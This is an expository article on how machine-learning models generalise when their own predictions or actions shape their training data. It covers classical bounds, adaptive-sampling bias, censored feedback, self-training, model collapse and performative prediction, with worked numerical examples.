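# How learning systems generalise when they train on data produced by their own actions

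## What changes when a model helps to produce its own training data

A machine-learning model generalises when it does well on cases outside its training data. Most of the mathematics of generalisation assumes that the model cannot influence the source of those data, but many working systems do. For example, a video service might train a model to predict which videos visitors will click on, show the videos with the highest predicted chance of a click, and train the next version on the recorded clicks. Videos that the old model ranked low are never shown, so the record holds nothing that could correct their ranking. Videos that it ranked high appear in prominent places, which makes people more likely to click on them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence their own targets, calls such recommendations self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts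 can be self-negating, because drivers switch to the road that was forecast to be clear and fill it.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs or actions change the data used to train it or its successor. The loop's effect on generalisation depends on which part of the data the model changes, so we first consider the case where it changes none of the data.

### The guarantee when there is no loop

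Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, which gives the probability of each possible example. For the video service, each example records a visitor, a video and whether the visitor clicked. Examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn independently from the same distribution. A distribution is fixed if the model's behaviour does not change it. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's average error on its training data and its expected error on new data from a stated distribution. The choice of that distribution is easy to overlook, but most of the trouble with feedback loops comes from it.

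Suppose that training picks one model from a finite list H of candidates after looking at n i.i.d. examples, and that the error on each example lies between 0 and 1. The simplest classical guarantee is

P(some model in H has a gap larger than e) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2ne²),

where |H| is the number of candidates. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a university textbook, derives it roughly as follows. Fix one candidate before the data arrive. Its training error is an average of n numbers, one per example. Because the training examples have the same distribution as future ones, the expected value of that average equals the candidate's expected error in future. Because the examples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies: an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value by e or more with probability at most 2exp(−2ne²).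 Then add up this probability over all |H| candidates, since the chance that at least one of them misleads is no larger than the sum of the separate chances.

The adding-up matters because training picks the candidate that looks best. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each applicant one trial shot. If enough bad archers try out, one of them will hit the bull's eye by luck.

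With a million models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for e:

e = √(ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) = √(17.5 / 20,000) ≈ 0.030.

So, with 95% confidence, every one of the million models has a true error within about 3 percentage points of its training error, including the one selected. For a single model fixed in advance, the same calculation gives a margin of 1.4 points. Searching through a million candidates only slightly more than doubles the margin, because it depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

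The formula is crude for large neural networks. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights trained on 10,000 examples, the list of possible models is so long that the formula gives an upper limit of about 745 on the gap, although no gap can exceed 1. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that such bounds in general can be valid but numerically loose. Sharper bounds replace the count of models with other measures of how much choice the training procedure has, but those in Seldin's chapter all depend on the same two assumptions, independence and an unchanged distribution.

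Each assumption justifies one step of the derivation, and each can fail on its own. Independence justifies using Hoeffding's inequality. If a data set consists of one random example copied 10,000 times, each copy has the right distribution, but a model that is wrong half the time will have a training error of either 0 or 1. This differs from the true error by 50 percentage points, however many copies there are. When the dependence is weaker, weaker guarantees are still possible. The unchanged distribution justifies the step from expected training error to future error. Seldin's example of this assumption failing is a language model that trains on *The Wall Street Journal* and is then applied to Twitter.

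A feedback loop can break the assumptions that training examples are independent and that they come from a fixed distribution. New examples depend on the current model, which depends on earlier examples, and deploying the model may also change the distribution. Seldin notes that the classical guarantees do not apply where deployment changes the environment, and gives the example of a network operator who predicts congestion on a link and then reroutes traffic, which invalidates the prediction.

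The list H also has to be fixed before the data arrive, and this condition is easier to break unnoticed. If engineers design new candidates after studying how earlier ones did on a test set, and then reuse that test set, they are searching a longer list than the one they put into the formula.

### Where the data leave the answer open

Many models can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on everything outside it. Inductive bias means the tendencies of a model and its training procedure that determine how the model behaves beyond that data. Regularisation is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well or better, such as a penalty on large weights. It can also be unintended. In a linear model with more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, the standard method of improving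 weights in small steps, reaches the smallest of these settings if it starts from zero. Zhao treats this implicit preference of the training algorithm as one of the field's organising questions.

When training data come from a fixed distribution that covers the cases of interest, more data usually correct a model's bad tendencies. This correction is weaker when the model influences which data it receives. Suppose the video service has very little data on recorded lectures and, with so little evidence, its model tends to predict a low click rate for them. The service then hides lectures, so the next record contains even fewer of them.

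### Four places where the model can enter

A model can change its population, the people or things it makes predictions about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the data distribution as a function of the model, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. D(θ) is called the induced distribution, and it describes the data that result from deploying that particular model. The classical theory is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, observe that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting its current users better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The change may be in who turns up, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away from a news site, or in what a given reader likes. They add that such shifts are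 not bad in themselves. For example, drivers want a collision alarm to make its own predictions false by helping them avoid the collision.

Other loops change the sample but not the population. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) makes this distinction. One of its cases is active learning, in which the model picks the examples whose labels would be most useful. Another is the bandit algorithm, which tries one option at a time and observes only the result of that option. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment learns nothing directly about how the others would have worked. People can also select data out of habit, without noticing. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a data set on coffee quality that cannot show whether people are right to avoid very cheap coffee, because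 those who collected the data avoid it themselves and included none.

A model can also generate inputs or labels. In self-training, a model learns from a small set of labelled examples, predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and adds its most confident predictions to the training set. Rodemann and Bailie treat this as another way to alter the sample, but it differs from selection because the new labels are only as accurate as the model that made them, while selected examples normally come with true labels. Models can also end up training on model-generated data by accident. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies what happens when model outputs end up on web pages that developers later scrape for training data.

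Finally, a model can take actions that determine the next situation it faces. Such a model is usually called a policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Seldin uses a medical example to separate this case from simple selection. Treating one patient does not change the next patient's condition, but a drug given on Monday changes the condition the doctor sees when treating the same patient again on Tuesday. A policy's mistake can therefore do harm beyond its immediate effect, because it changes which decisions come up afterwards.

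Real systems combine these. The video service selects its sample whenever it ranks videos. If people's tastes follow what they watch, it also changes its population. If it tags videos automatically and trains on the tags, it generates labels. With autoplay, each choice helps to determine the situation in which it makes the next one. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the component of a decision-making system that the decision affects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) summarises that scheme and notes that several loops can occur together. The fourfold division used here is instead based on how the guarantee fails. Selection hides part of the true distribution without altering it, whereas a change in the population shifts the distribution.

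### A small gap next to a large error

Write the error that matters as a sum of three terms:

error on the distribution of interest = training error + gap on the distribution that produced the data + difference in error between the two distributions.

The classical guarantee limits the middle term but not the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the service has only ever shown a tenth of its catalogue and that the logged examples are independent, as the guarantee requires. If the model's training error is 2% and the guarantee adds at most 3 points, its error on the videos shown is at most 5%. On the other nine tenths, the model could be no better than a coin toss. With an error of 5% on the videos shown, its error over the whole catalogue would then be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50% = 45.5%, of which 40.5 points come from the last term. Ten times as much data of the same kind would reduce the middle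 term from 3 points to about 0.9, but the error over the whole catalogue would still be about 45.3%.

Scoring a model against labels it produced itself hides its mistakes. If a classifier that gets 30% of photographs wrong labels 10,000 new ones and is scored against those labels, its measured error is zero. Its measured error is also zero on any further photographs labelled in the same way, so the generalisation gap is zero, even though the classifier still gets 30% of photographs wrong.

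Feedback loops can drift in this direction over time. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) analyses systems that retrain repeatedly on data their predictions have influenced, and has a lemma on how the residuals, the differences between predictions and recorded outcomes, shrink towards zero in a positive feedback loop. An engineer watching only the residuals would see steady improvement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of situation, where a model looks optimal on the data its own deployment produces, to an echo chamber. A model with lower error may well exist, but an engineer could not identify it from those data.

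### What has to come from outside

Whether a loop can correct itself depends on whether it receives an outside signal, meaning information that the model did not produce. Outside signals include fresh real data, a correct verifier (a test, program or person that accepts or rejects outputs), and a known symmetry, such as the fact that a mirror image of a cat still shows a cat. The clicks in the video service also count because people make them, but they carry information about the videos on the screen and only indirectly about the rest.

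The case for needing such a signal is a short piece of information theory, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out for models that train on generated data. Let X be the facts about the world that the model is supposed to capture, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the old and the new model. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. In a closed loop the old model generates data, and the new model learns from those data and from nothing else except chance. The information that both models together carry about X splits in two ways:

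I(X; Z₀) + I(X; Z₁ | Z₀) = I(X; Z₁) + I(X; Z₀ | Z₁).

The new model adds no information about X to what the old model contains, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z₁) ≤ I(X; Z₀), which is the data-processing inequality. If training also uses a signal S, the upper bound on I(X; Z₁) becomes I(X; Z₀) + I(X; S | Z₀), where the added term is the information about X that S adds to the old model.

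Suppose X is a fair coin flip and the old model's answer is right with probability 0.9. That answer carries 0.53 bits of information about X. If the new model learns from a copy of the answer that is flipped one time in ten, it is right with probability 0.82 and carries 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, and no copy can carry more. But an independent source that is also right nine times in ten, combined with the old model's answer, would bring the total to 0.74 bits.

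Li and colleagues point out that random sampling gives a more varied pool of outputs, but picking out the good ones still requires information about the task. The selection signal must also stay consistent between rounds. The same researchers report training a judge model on its own earlier judgements to decide whether responses met criteria that it had to infer. Over successive rounds it accepted fewer and fewer responses, and in the end almost none, although the responses had not changed. This is an anecdote from unfinished work, reported without figures, but it illustrates how a closed loop can drift even when each round seems reasonable.

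Li and colleagues go further and treat model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity under repeated training on generated data, as the predicted outcome of a closed loop. This does not follow from the inequality alone. The inequality limits how much information a model has, but a model can use that information poorly. Training on its own outputs can still change which of several solutions it settles on, and can make knowledge that was hard to extract easy to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this objection. Shannon's theory, from which the inequality comes, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already contain every good move. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, started with the rules and no human games and reached superhuman strength. They argue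 that it would be wrong to conclude that it learned almost nothing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts the same distinction. It says that a fixed computation cannot create information about an external mechanism, but that more computation can improve access to information already present. AlphaZero is also not quite a closed loop, because the rules, which the network did not write, determined who won each game.

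Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can reduce its errors or reinforce them. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions at random, with a 60% chance of being right each time. If it answers each question 101 times, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time. A new model trained on the majority answers will make far fewer mistakes, with no outside information. But this works only on questions where the right answer was already more likely. If the model has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority answer is wrong about 98% of the time. The votes tend to split about 60 to 40 in both cases, so the split doesn't show whether the majority is right.

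## Error guarantees when the training examples depend on one another

A simple average can be biased when past results decide which examples a system collects next, even if the system does not change the population it samples from and receives true labels. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once, then a second time only if the first toss lands heads. Half the time the first toss is tails and the share of heads is 0. Otherwise the second toss makes the share 1 or 0.5 with equal chance, for an average of 0.75. The expected share is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, below the coin's true 0.5 probability of heads.

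The bias comes from the number of tosses. A bad start ends the experiment and stands as the final result, while a second toss dilutes a good start. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula:

bias = −Cov(average, number of observations) / E(number of observations).

For the coin, this is −0.1875 / 1.5 = −0.125. They also prove that the expected total is correct, and the experiment yields 0.75 heads in 1.5 tosses on average. If the experiment were repeated many times, half of all the tosses would be heads, but averaging the proportion of heads from each repetition would give 0.375.

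Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the average for every option is biased downwards if the collection rule favours options that have done well so far and if the results of an option it passes over do not affect its choice among the others. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. In the paper's simulations, the bias for the best option soon vanished under an algorithm that allowed for uncertainty about rarely tried options, but it persisted under a greedy algorithm, which always picked the current leader and could abandon the best option after a few unlucky results.

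The bias can also be positive. If you toss a fair coin until the first head, the expected share of heads is 0.69. Picking the option with the highest average at the end also tends to bias that average upward, and Shin and colleagues show that the net bias can be positive when adaptive sampling, stopping and choosing occur together. In the video service, the recorded click rate may be too low for a typical video but too high for the one chosen for the front page.

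### Weighting by the chance of collection

The standard correction divides each observation by the probability of collecting it. Suppose the second toss always takes place after heads but only with probability 0.2 after tails. The corrected estimate counts a missing toss as 0, leaves the result unchanged after heads, and multiplies it by 5 after tails. Its expected value is 0.5 after heads and 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 after tails, so it is unbiased. But its variance is 1.25, compared with 0.25 for a toss that always takes place, because after tails the estimate is usually 0 and occasionally 5. It therefore needs five times as many repetitions to reach the same precision.

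If the coin is never tossed again after tails, weighting cannot correct the estimate, because there are no tosses after tails to weight. We could assume that those tosses would behave like tosses after heads. A bank that makes the equivalent assumption supposes that rejected applicants would have repaid their loans as often as accepted ones, which it cannot confirm from its records.

Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the repair from averages to trained models. In their setting, a system sees a situation, takes an action and observes the outcome. The situations, and the outcomes of each action in a given situation, follow fixed distributions, but the rule for choosing actions can depend on all earlier data. Training minimises the average loss after multiplying the loss on example t by

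g*(action | situation) / gₜ(action | situation),

where gₜ is the probability with which the system chose that action at the time, and g* is a reference rule that the analyst picks, such as taking every action equally often. The resulting guarantee concerns error under g*, whatever mixture of actions the system actually took.

For model classes that are not too rich, the excess error over the best model in the class shrinks in proportion to √(γ/T), where T is the number of observations and γ is an upper limit on the weights, averaged over time. With a constant rate of random exploration, this gives the usual 1/√T. But bandit algorithms tend to explore less as they learn. If the exploration rate falls as t^(−β), the excess error shrinks as T^(−(1−β)/2). Ignoring constants, the guarantee is then about as tight as one from T^(1−β) observations with constant exploration. For 100,000 observations,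 that number is about 2,150 when β = 1/3 and about 316 when β = 1/2.

An earlier analysis of policies trained on such data proved a rate of only T^(−(1/2−β)), which gives no guarantee at β = 1/2. Bibaut and colleagues' rate matches a known lower limit, so no method can guarantee a better one from the exploration rate alone. Faster rates are possible with further assumptions, such as that the best action is usually better than the others by a clear margin.

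They also turned 51 classification data sets into bandit problems, ran a system on each for 100,000 rounds with β = 1/3, and trained regression models on the logs. The test data came from uniformly random actions. Weighted training clearly beat unweighted training for linear models. A linear model usually cannot fit every case at once, so the weights affect which cases it fits best. The weights made little difference for decision trees, which could fit the data better.

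### When some cases are never observed

A bank starts with an i.i.d. sample of past borrowers at all credit scores, then sets a cutoff and lends only to people above it. From then on it learns only whether those people repay, so its exploration rate below the cutoff is zero. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) bounds the largest error in the estimated distribution of credit scores in this setting, separately for people who repay and people who default, and uses the result to bound the classifier's generalisation gap.

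The bound has one term for scores above the cutoff, which shrinks as the bank makes more loans, and another for scores below it, which does not. Suppose the original sample includes 1,000 people who repaid, and exactly half of them scored below the cutoff, matching the true share. At 95% confidence, the bound cannot guarantee an error in the score distribution smaller than 0.5 × √(ln 40 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03, even after a million new loans.

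Accepting some applicants below the cutoff can tighten the error bound. In a simulated example, Yang and colleagues started with 8,000 people, let another 40,000 arrive, set the cutoff at 8 and explored scores between 6 and 8. Their bound improved on the bound without exploration only once the lender accepted about 10% of applicants in that range. At about 20%, it was nearly as tight as if the lender had accepted them all. The 10% threshold is partly a product of the proof, which splits the scores into three regions and adds an error term for each. A lender who accepts 5% has more information than one who accepts nobody in that range, and could discard the extra records if they didn't help. Below a score of 6, where the lender accepts nobody, the constant error remains.

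### Doing without independence

The finite-class bound of the previous section used independence to show that an average of observed errors is close to its expected value. A weaker property is enough. Fix a model in advance and let ℓₜ be its error on example t, between 0 and 1. Let μₜ be the expected value of that error given everything that happened before round t. The difference μₜ − ℓₜ has an expected value of zero given the past, whatever the past was. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of winnings in a fair game. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives

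P(average of μₜ − average of ℓₜ ≥ e) ≤ exp(−2ne²).

This expression is the same as for independent examples. Hoeffding's proof uses independence to multiply together one factor per example. When the examples are dependent, one can instead bound the factors one round at a time, starting from the last and treating everything earlier as known.

With a million candidate models and 10,000 examples, the margin is still about 3 percentage points, but the guarantee now concerns the average of μₜ, the model's average error on the distributions from which the loop drew its examples. In the earlier data set of 10,000 identical copies, the first copy determines all the others, so μₜ equals ℓₜ from the second round onwards. The bound still holds, but it doesn't limit the model's error on examples that differ from the copied one.

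Training usually produces a sequence of models, and online-to-batch conversion scores each one on the next example before updating it. Each model depends only on earlier examples, so the differences between expected and observed errors again form a martingale, and the bound doesn't need to add up failure probabilities across all candidate models. After 10,000 rounds, with 95% confidence, the models' average expected error is at most √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points above their average observed error. If the distribution is fixed, this average expected error is also the expected error on new data of a model drawn at random from the sequence. A bound on regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison policy, then relates this error to that of the best model in the class.

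In a feedback loop, each model's score applies only to the data distribution in its own round. A model that scored well in round 100 may receive quite different data if an engineer redeploys it in round 10,000.

*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) applies one martingale step of this kind to a learner that weights several models and samples one each round. The margin depends on how much the models' losses differ under the current weights. With 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the margin averages about 1.2 percentage points per round if the variance of the losses is always 0.25, the maximum, and about 0.25 percentage points if the variance is always 0.01. The probability in this theorem comes from the learner's sampling. The theorem limits losses on the sequence that occurred, so a guarantee for new data needs a further assumption about where the data come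 from.

Adding up over a finite list of models doesn't work when the class of models is infinite. For i.i.d. data, the usual solution is to count how many different patterns of predictions the class can produce on a sample. Dependence can make this count much larger. For example, classifiers that answer "yes" above some threshold on a line can produce only 11 patterns on ten fixed points. But suppose someone places each new point after seeing the previous labels, always in the middle of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Then all 1,024 sequences of ten labels fit some threshold, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the labels follow a rule. Sequential complexity measures count patterns over every course the data could take.

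How much this matters depends on what the loop can influence. In the setting of Bibaut and colleagues, the system chooses actions but not the situations it meets. For a fixed class of models, their sequential measure then reduces to the ordinary one, and the loop weakens the guarantee through the weights. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) similarly applies i.i.d. methods to the people who enter an experiment and martingale methods to the randomness that remains once their characteristics are known.

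### Models that start near a good guess

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far training has moved from an initial guess. The guess is a prior π, a distribution over models that one fixes before the data arrive. Training ends with another distribution ρ, the posterior, and the relative entropy D(ρ‖π) measures how far it is from the prior. Seldin and co-authors published versions for martingales in 2012, including one for bandits, which *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) cites. A recent form, in *Information on trajectories* (2026), holds at every round simultaneously. For errors between 0 and 1, it implies that with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), at every round n,

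average gap under ρ < (D(ρ‖π) + x) / (λn) + λ/8,

where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. If the prior gives equal weight to a million models and training selects one, D is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. With x = 3, n = 10,000 and the best λ for that n, the margin is 2.9 points, almost the same as from the finite-class formula.

A martingale bound that uses a prior can favour some models over others. *Information on trajectories* compares two priors for a deep network, with the same data and classifier. An uninformed prior gave a vacuous bound, and a prior centred on the pretrained weights gave a tight one. Centring the prior this way makes martingale bounds usable for large networks that training changes only a little. The weights at the centre must be fixed before the examples in the bound arrive, and the bound still concerns the distributions that the loop visited.

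### Limiting how far the sample can move

Rodemann and Bailie seek a guarantee for the original population instead. They build on *Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024), which gives a framework for algorithms that fit a model, use it to alter the sample, and fit again. *Reciprocal Learning* proves that the model and the sample eventually stop changing under three conditions, though the final model can still be wrong. The conditions are that the algorithm removes data as well as adding them, makes probabilistic predictions, and selects data with some randomness or regularisation.

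Rodemann and Bailie measure movement by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must shift the points of one distribution to turn it into another. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, the average losses under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. This leads to

true error − training error in round T ≤ L × (distance from the population to the first sample + distance from the first sample to the sample in round T).

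The first sample is i.i.d., so known results limit its distance from the population. The algorithm's design limits the other distance.

In one example, a classifier predicts pipeline failures from age and pressure. It starts with 10,000 labelled pipelines and changes one data point per round, using its own predictions as labels. At 95% confidence, the calculation gives a contribution to the gap of 0.1627 from the first distance and 0.0244 from 100 rounds of self-labelling, for a total of 0.1871 in units of logistic loss. To keep the gap below 0.2, self-labelling has to stop after 153 rounds.

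Counting the replaced points gives almost the same contribution from self-labelling. After 100 replacements, at most 1% of the sample has changed, and no point has moved further than √3, the width of the data space. With Rodemann and Bailie's value of L, √2, self-labelling adds at most 0.01 × √2 × √3 ≈ 0.0245. Rodemann and Bailie instead assume that the new sample depends smoothly on the old sample and the model, which limits each movement to a multiple of the previous one. But their proof leaves out the part of each movement that comes from the change in the model, and the movements could grow once that part is included. Counting avoids this problem and gives a limit of 152 rounds.

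The numbers in the example have more serious problems. The stated constants give a factor of 12, but the calculation uses 3. With 12, the first distance alone contributes 0.258, so the engineer could not label even one pipeline. L must also measure how much the loss changes with the data, but the proof and the example use how much it changes with the model's parameters. With parameters of up to 100 in each of two directions, the loss can change by up to 141 per unit of movement in the features, not 1.4. The argument still works for losses that vary smoothly with the data, but the figure of 153 rounds does not hold.

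Even with correct constants, the bound is loose for data with many features. In d dimensions, the limit on the first distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes eight times as much data in three dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty. The theorems that, without using the observed data, compare the model with the best possible one also require a strongly convex loss, which excludes multi-layer neural networks.

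The bound also does not account for whether new data improve the sample. If an expert correctly labels 100 pipelines of a kind that the first sample lacked, the sample moves towards the population, but the bound adds the same amount as it would for an equal movement away. Rodemann and Bailie acknowledge this limitation and accept it because practitioners usually cannot verify that new labels are correct, whereas they can inspect the algorithm's design.

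Another of their theorems drops the limit on movement and instead uses each new model's error on the first sample. Its bound is any increase in that error relative to the first model, plus terms that depend on the sample's size and the richness of the model class. This works for neural networks with a smooth loss and takes one extra evaluation per round. But the first model had the lowest error on that sample, so the increase is never negative, and the theorem cannot certify that the loop has improved the model. Labelled examples not used in training or selection can show an improvement if they come from the population on which the model will be used.

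## Retraining on a population that the model has changed

If deploying a model changes the population, labelled examples collected beforehand are no longer a reliable test of it. After a lender introduces a new credit score, for example, applicants may soon open or close accounts to improve their scores, so the lender's earlier examples would no longer match its applicants. The usual remedy is to retrain on new data after each deployment, but this process may never converge, or may converge to a bad model.

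Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of this process in *Performative Prediction*, the founding paper of the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed under the same title. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D, and let D(θ) again be the distribution that θ induces. A model θ is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it induces:

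Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would induce:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

An engineer can check stability with data collected under the current model, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

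Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a visible mark x, either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the bias that exists regardless of the forecast and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the result. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

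A stable forecast must equal the probability it brings about, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). When μ = ε = 0.2, θ = 0.25. For a coin marked +1, the model then forecasts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

The optimal forecast minimises the expected loss with θ in both places, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3. For a coin marked +1, this model forecasts 83% and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The forecast is wrong, but its expected loss is only 0.1833, because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

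Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects and call them learning and steering. On data collected under the stable model, the exaggerated forecast has a loss of 0.1944, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying it then changes the coin and lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. An engineer who tested the optimal model on current data would therefore reject it. Rejecting it may be the right choice, because "optimal" here means only that the loss is low. If the coin stands for a person's chance of repaying a loan, the person may prefer an accurate forecast to one that pushes them towards a predictable outcome.

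### When retraining settles down

Stable forecasts exist under quite weak conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the argument to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed in 1954 that a public prediction can come true even if it changes what people do. Suppose a published forecast and the outcome it leads to both lie between 0 and 1. If a plot of the outcome against the forecast has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

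Retraining might still fail to find the crossing. For the coin, each round sets the new θ to 0.2 + 0.2 times the old one. Starting from 0, this gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and the distance to the stable value of 0.25 shrinks to a fifth in each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way, from any starting point and to a single stable model, whenever

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population. Two models whose parameters are a distance r apart induce distributions that are at most εr apart in Wasserstein distance. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters changes when a data point moves by one unit. The curvature γ is the least amount by which that slope rises per unit of distance from the minimum. A loss with positive γ is strongly convex.

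The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models a distance r apart:

1. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the two average-loss curves differ by at most βεr.
2. At the minimum of the first curve its own slope is zero, so the slope of the second curve there is at most βεr.
3. That slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the second curve's minimum, so the two minima are at most (εβ/γ)r apart.

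If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so it moves every other model towards the stable one. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ = ε = 0.2, which is the factor in the sequence above.

In the lending case, ε measures how easily applicants can change their records. Perdomo and colleagues simulate applicants who want a low predicted risk of default but incur a penalty for changing their records, equal to the squared size of the change divided by 2ε. With a linear score, an applicant's best response is to shift the records by −εθ. A larger ε makes it harder for retraining to converge.

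When the condition fails, retraining can cycle forever. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which the population barely responds to the model. The loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying the model makes the outcome y equal to εθ. Retraining treats y as fixed, so the loss is linear in θ and its minimum is at one end of the range. Each round therefore moves θ to the opposite end, however small ε is. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)θ² makes the loss curved. Each round then replaces θ with −(ε/λ)θ, and retraining converges if λ is larger than ε.

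When the model strongly influences the population, convergence does not guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss changes per unit of movement in the data, so the two are close when ε is small. But they also show that the performative risk, meaning the risk of each model on the data it induces, can curve downwards even when ε < γ/β, and retraining can then converge to the worst model available.

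Suppose a shop stocks a quantity θ between 0 and 1. Storage costs θ²/2, and the shop earns a margin y on each unit sold. Fuller shelves attract customers who pay more, so y = 0.8θ. If the owner treats last month's margin as fixed, the most profitable stock is θ = y, which is 0.8 times last month's stock. A shop that starts full stocks 1, then 0.8, then 0.64, and its profit of 0.3θ² falls from 0.30 to 0.19 to 0.12. Stock and profit both approach zero, although keeping the shelves full would have earned the most. The convergence condition holds, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8. The bound on the distance to the optimum also holds, but it is 1.6, and no two possible stocks differ by more than 1.

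All of this assumes that the engineer sees the entire induced distribution in each round. With finite samples, the number of examples that Perdomo and colleagues' analysis requires per round grows exponentially with the number of features. Later work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, which the survey describes, avoids this by taking one small gradient step per example. If the steps shrink suitably and the noise is limited, the method converges under the same condition, ε < γ/β, even if the engineer deploys every update immediately.

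Deploying every update can be expensive, so the engineer may prefer to collect more data before each deployment. Suppose she wants to cut the average squared distance to the stable model by a factor of 100. If she deploys after every example, she needs about 100 times as many examples and deployments. If she instead collects a number of examples proportional to k² before the k-th deployment, she needs only about ten times as many deployments, but 1,000 times as many examples.

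### A penalty that controls feedback

On a large platform, the model's influence may be too strong for these results to apply. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does in that case if the outcome also has a component that the model cannot affect. In his example, a video service like the earlier one predicts watch times instead of clicks. After the service deploys a model f, the average watch time of video x is

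a f*(x) + b f(x).

The stable signal f* might be the video's quality. The number a is the strength of that signal, and b is how strongly the model affects watch time by choosing what to display.

The service then fits a new model g to the recorded watch times Y by minimising the average of (g(x) − Y)² + d g(x)², where d is the size of a penalty on large predictions. For a single video, setting the derivative to zero gives g(x) − (average of Y) + d g(x) = 0. Solving for g(x) and inserting the average watch time gives Hardt's update:

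next model = (a f* + b f)/(1 + d).

Retraining leaves the model unchanged only if the model equals a f*/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the model's difference from this stable point by b/(1 + d), so unless the model starts there, retraining converges if and only if |b| < 1 + d.

Suppose that a = 0.2 and b = 1.5, so the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. Without a penalty, the first four rounds of retraining from zero produce 0.2 f*, 0.5 f*, 0.95 f* and 1.63 f*, and the predictions keep growing. With d = 1, the first three rounds produce 0.1 f*, 0.175 f* and 0.231 f*, and the predictions converge to 0.4 f*.

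The process without a penalty also has a stable point, at −0.4 f*, which ranks the videos backwards. There the service predicts short watch times for its best videos and ranks them low, so people hardly watch them and the prediction is correct: 0.2 f* + 1.5 × (−0.4 f*) = −0.4 f*. Negative values make sense if one measures watch time relative to an average. Retraining moves away from this point unless it starts exactly there. With the penalty, retraining converges to a model that ranks the videos correctly.

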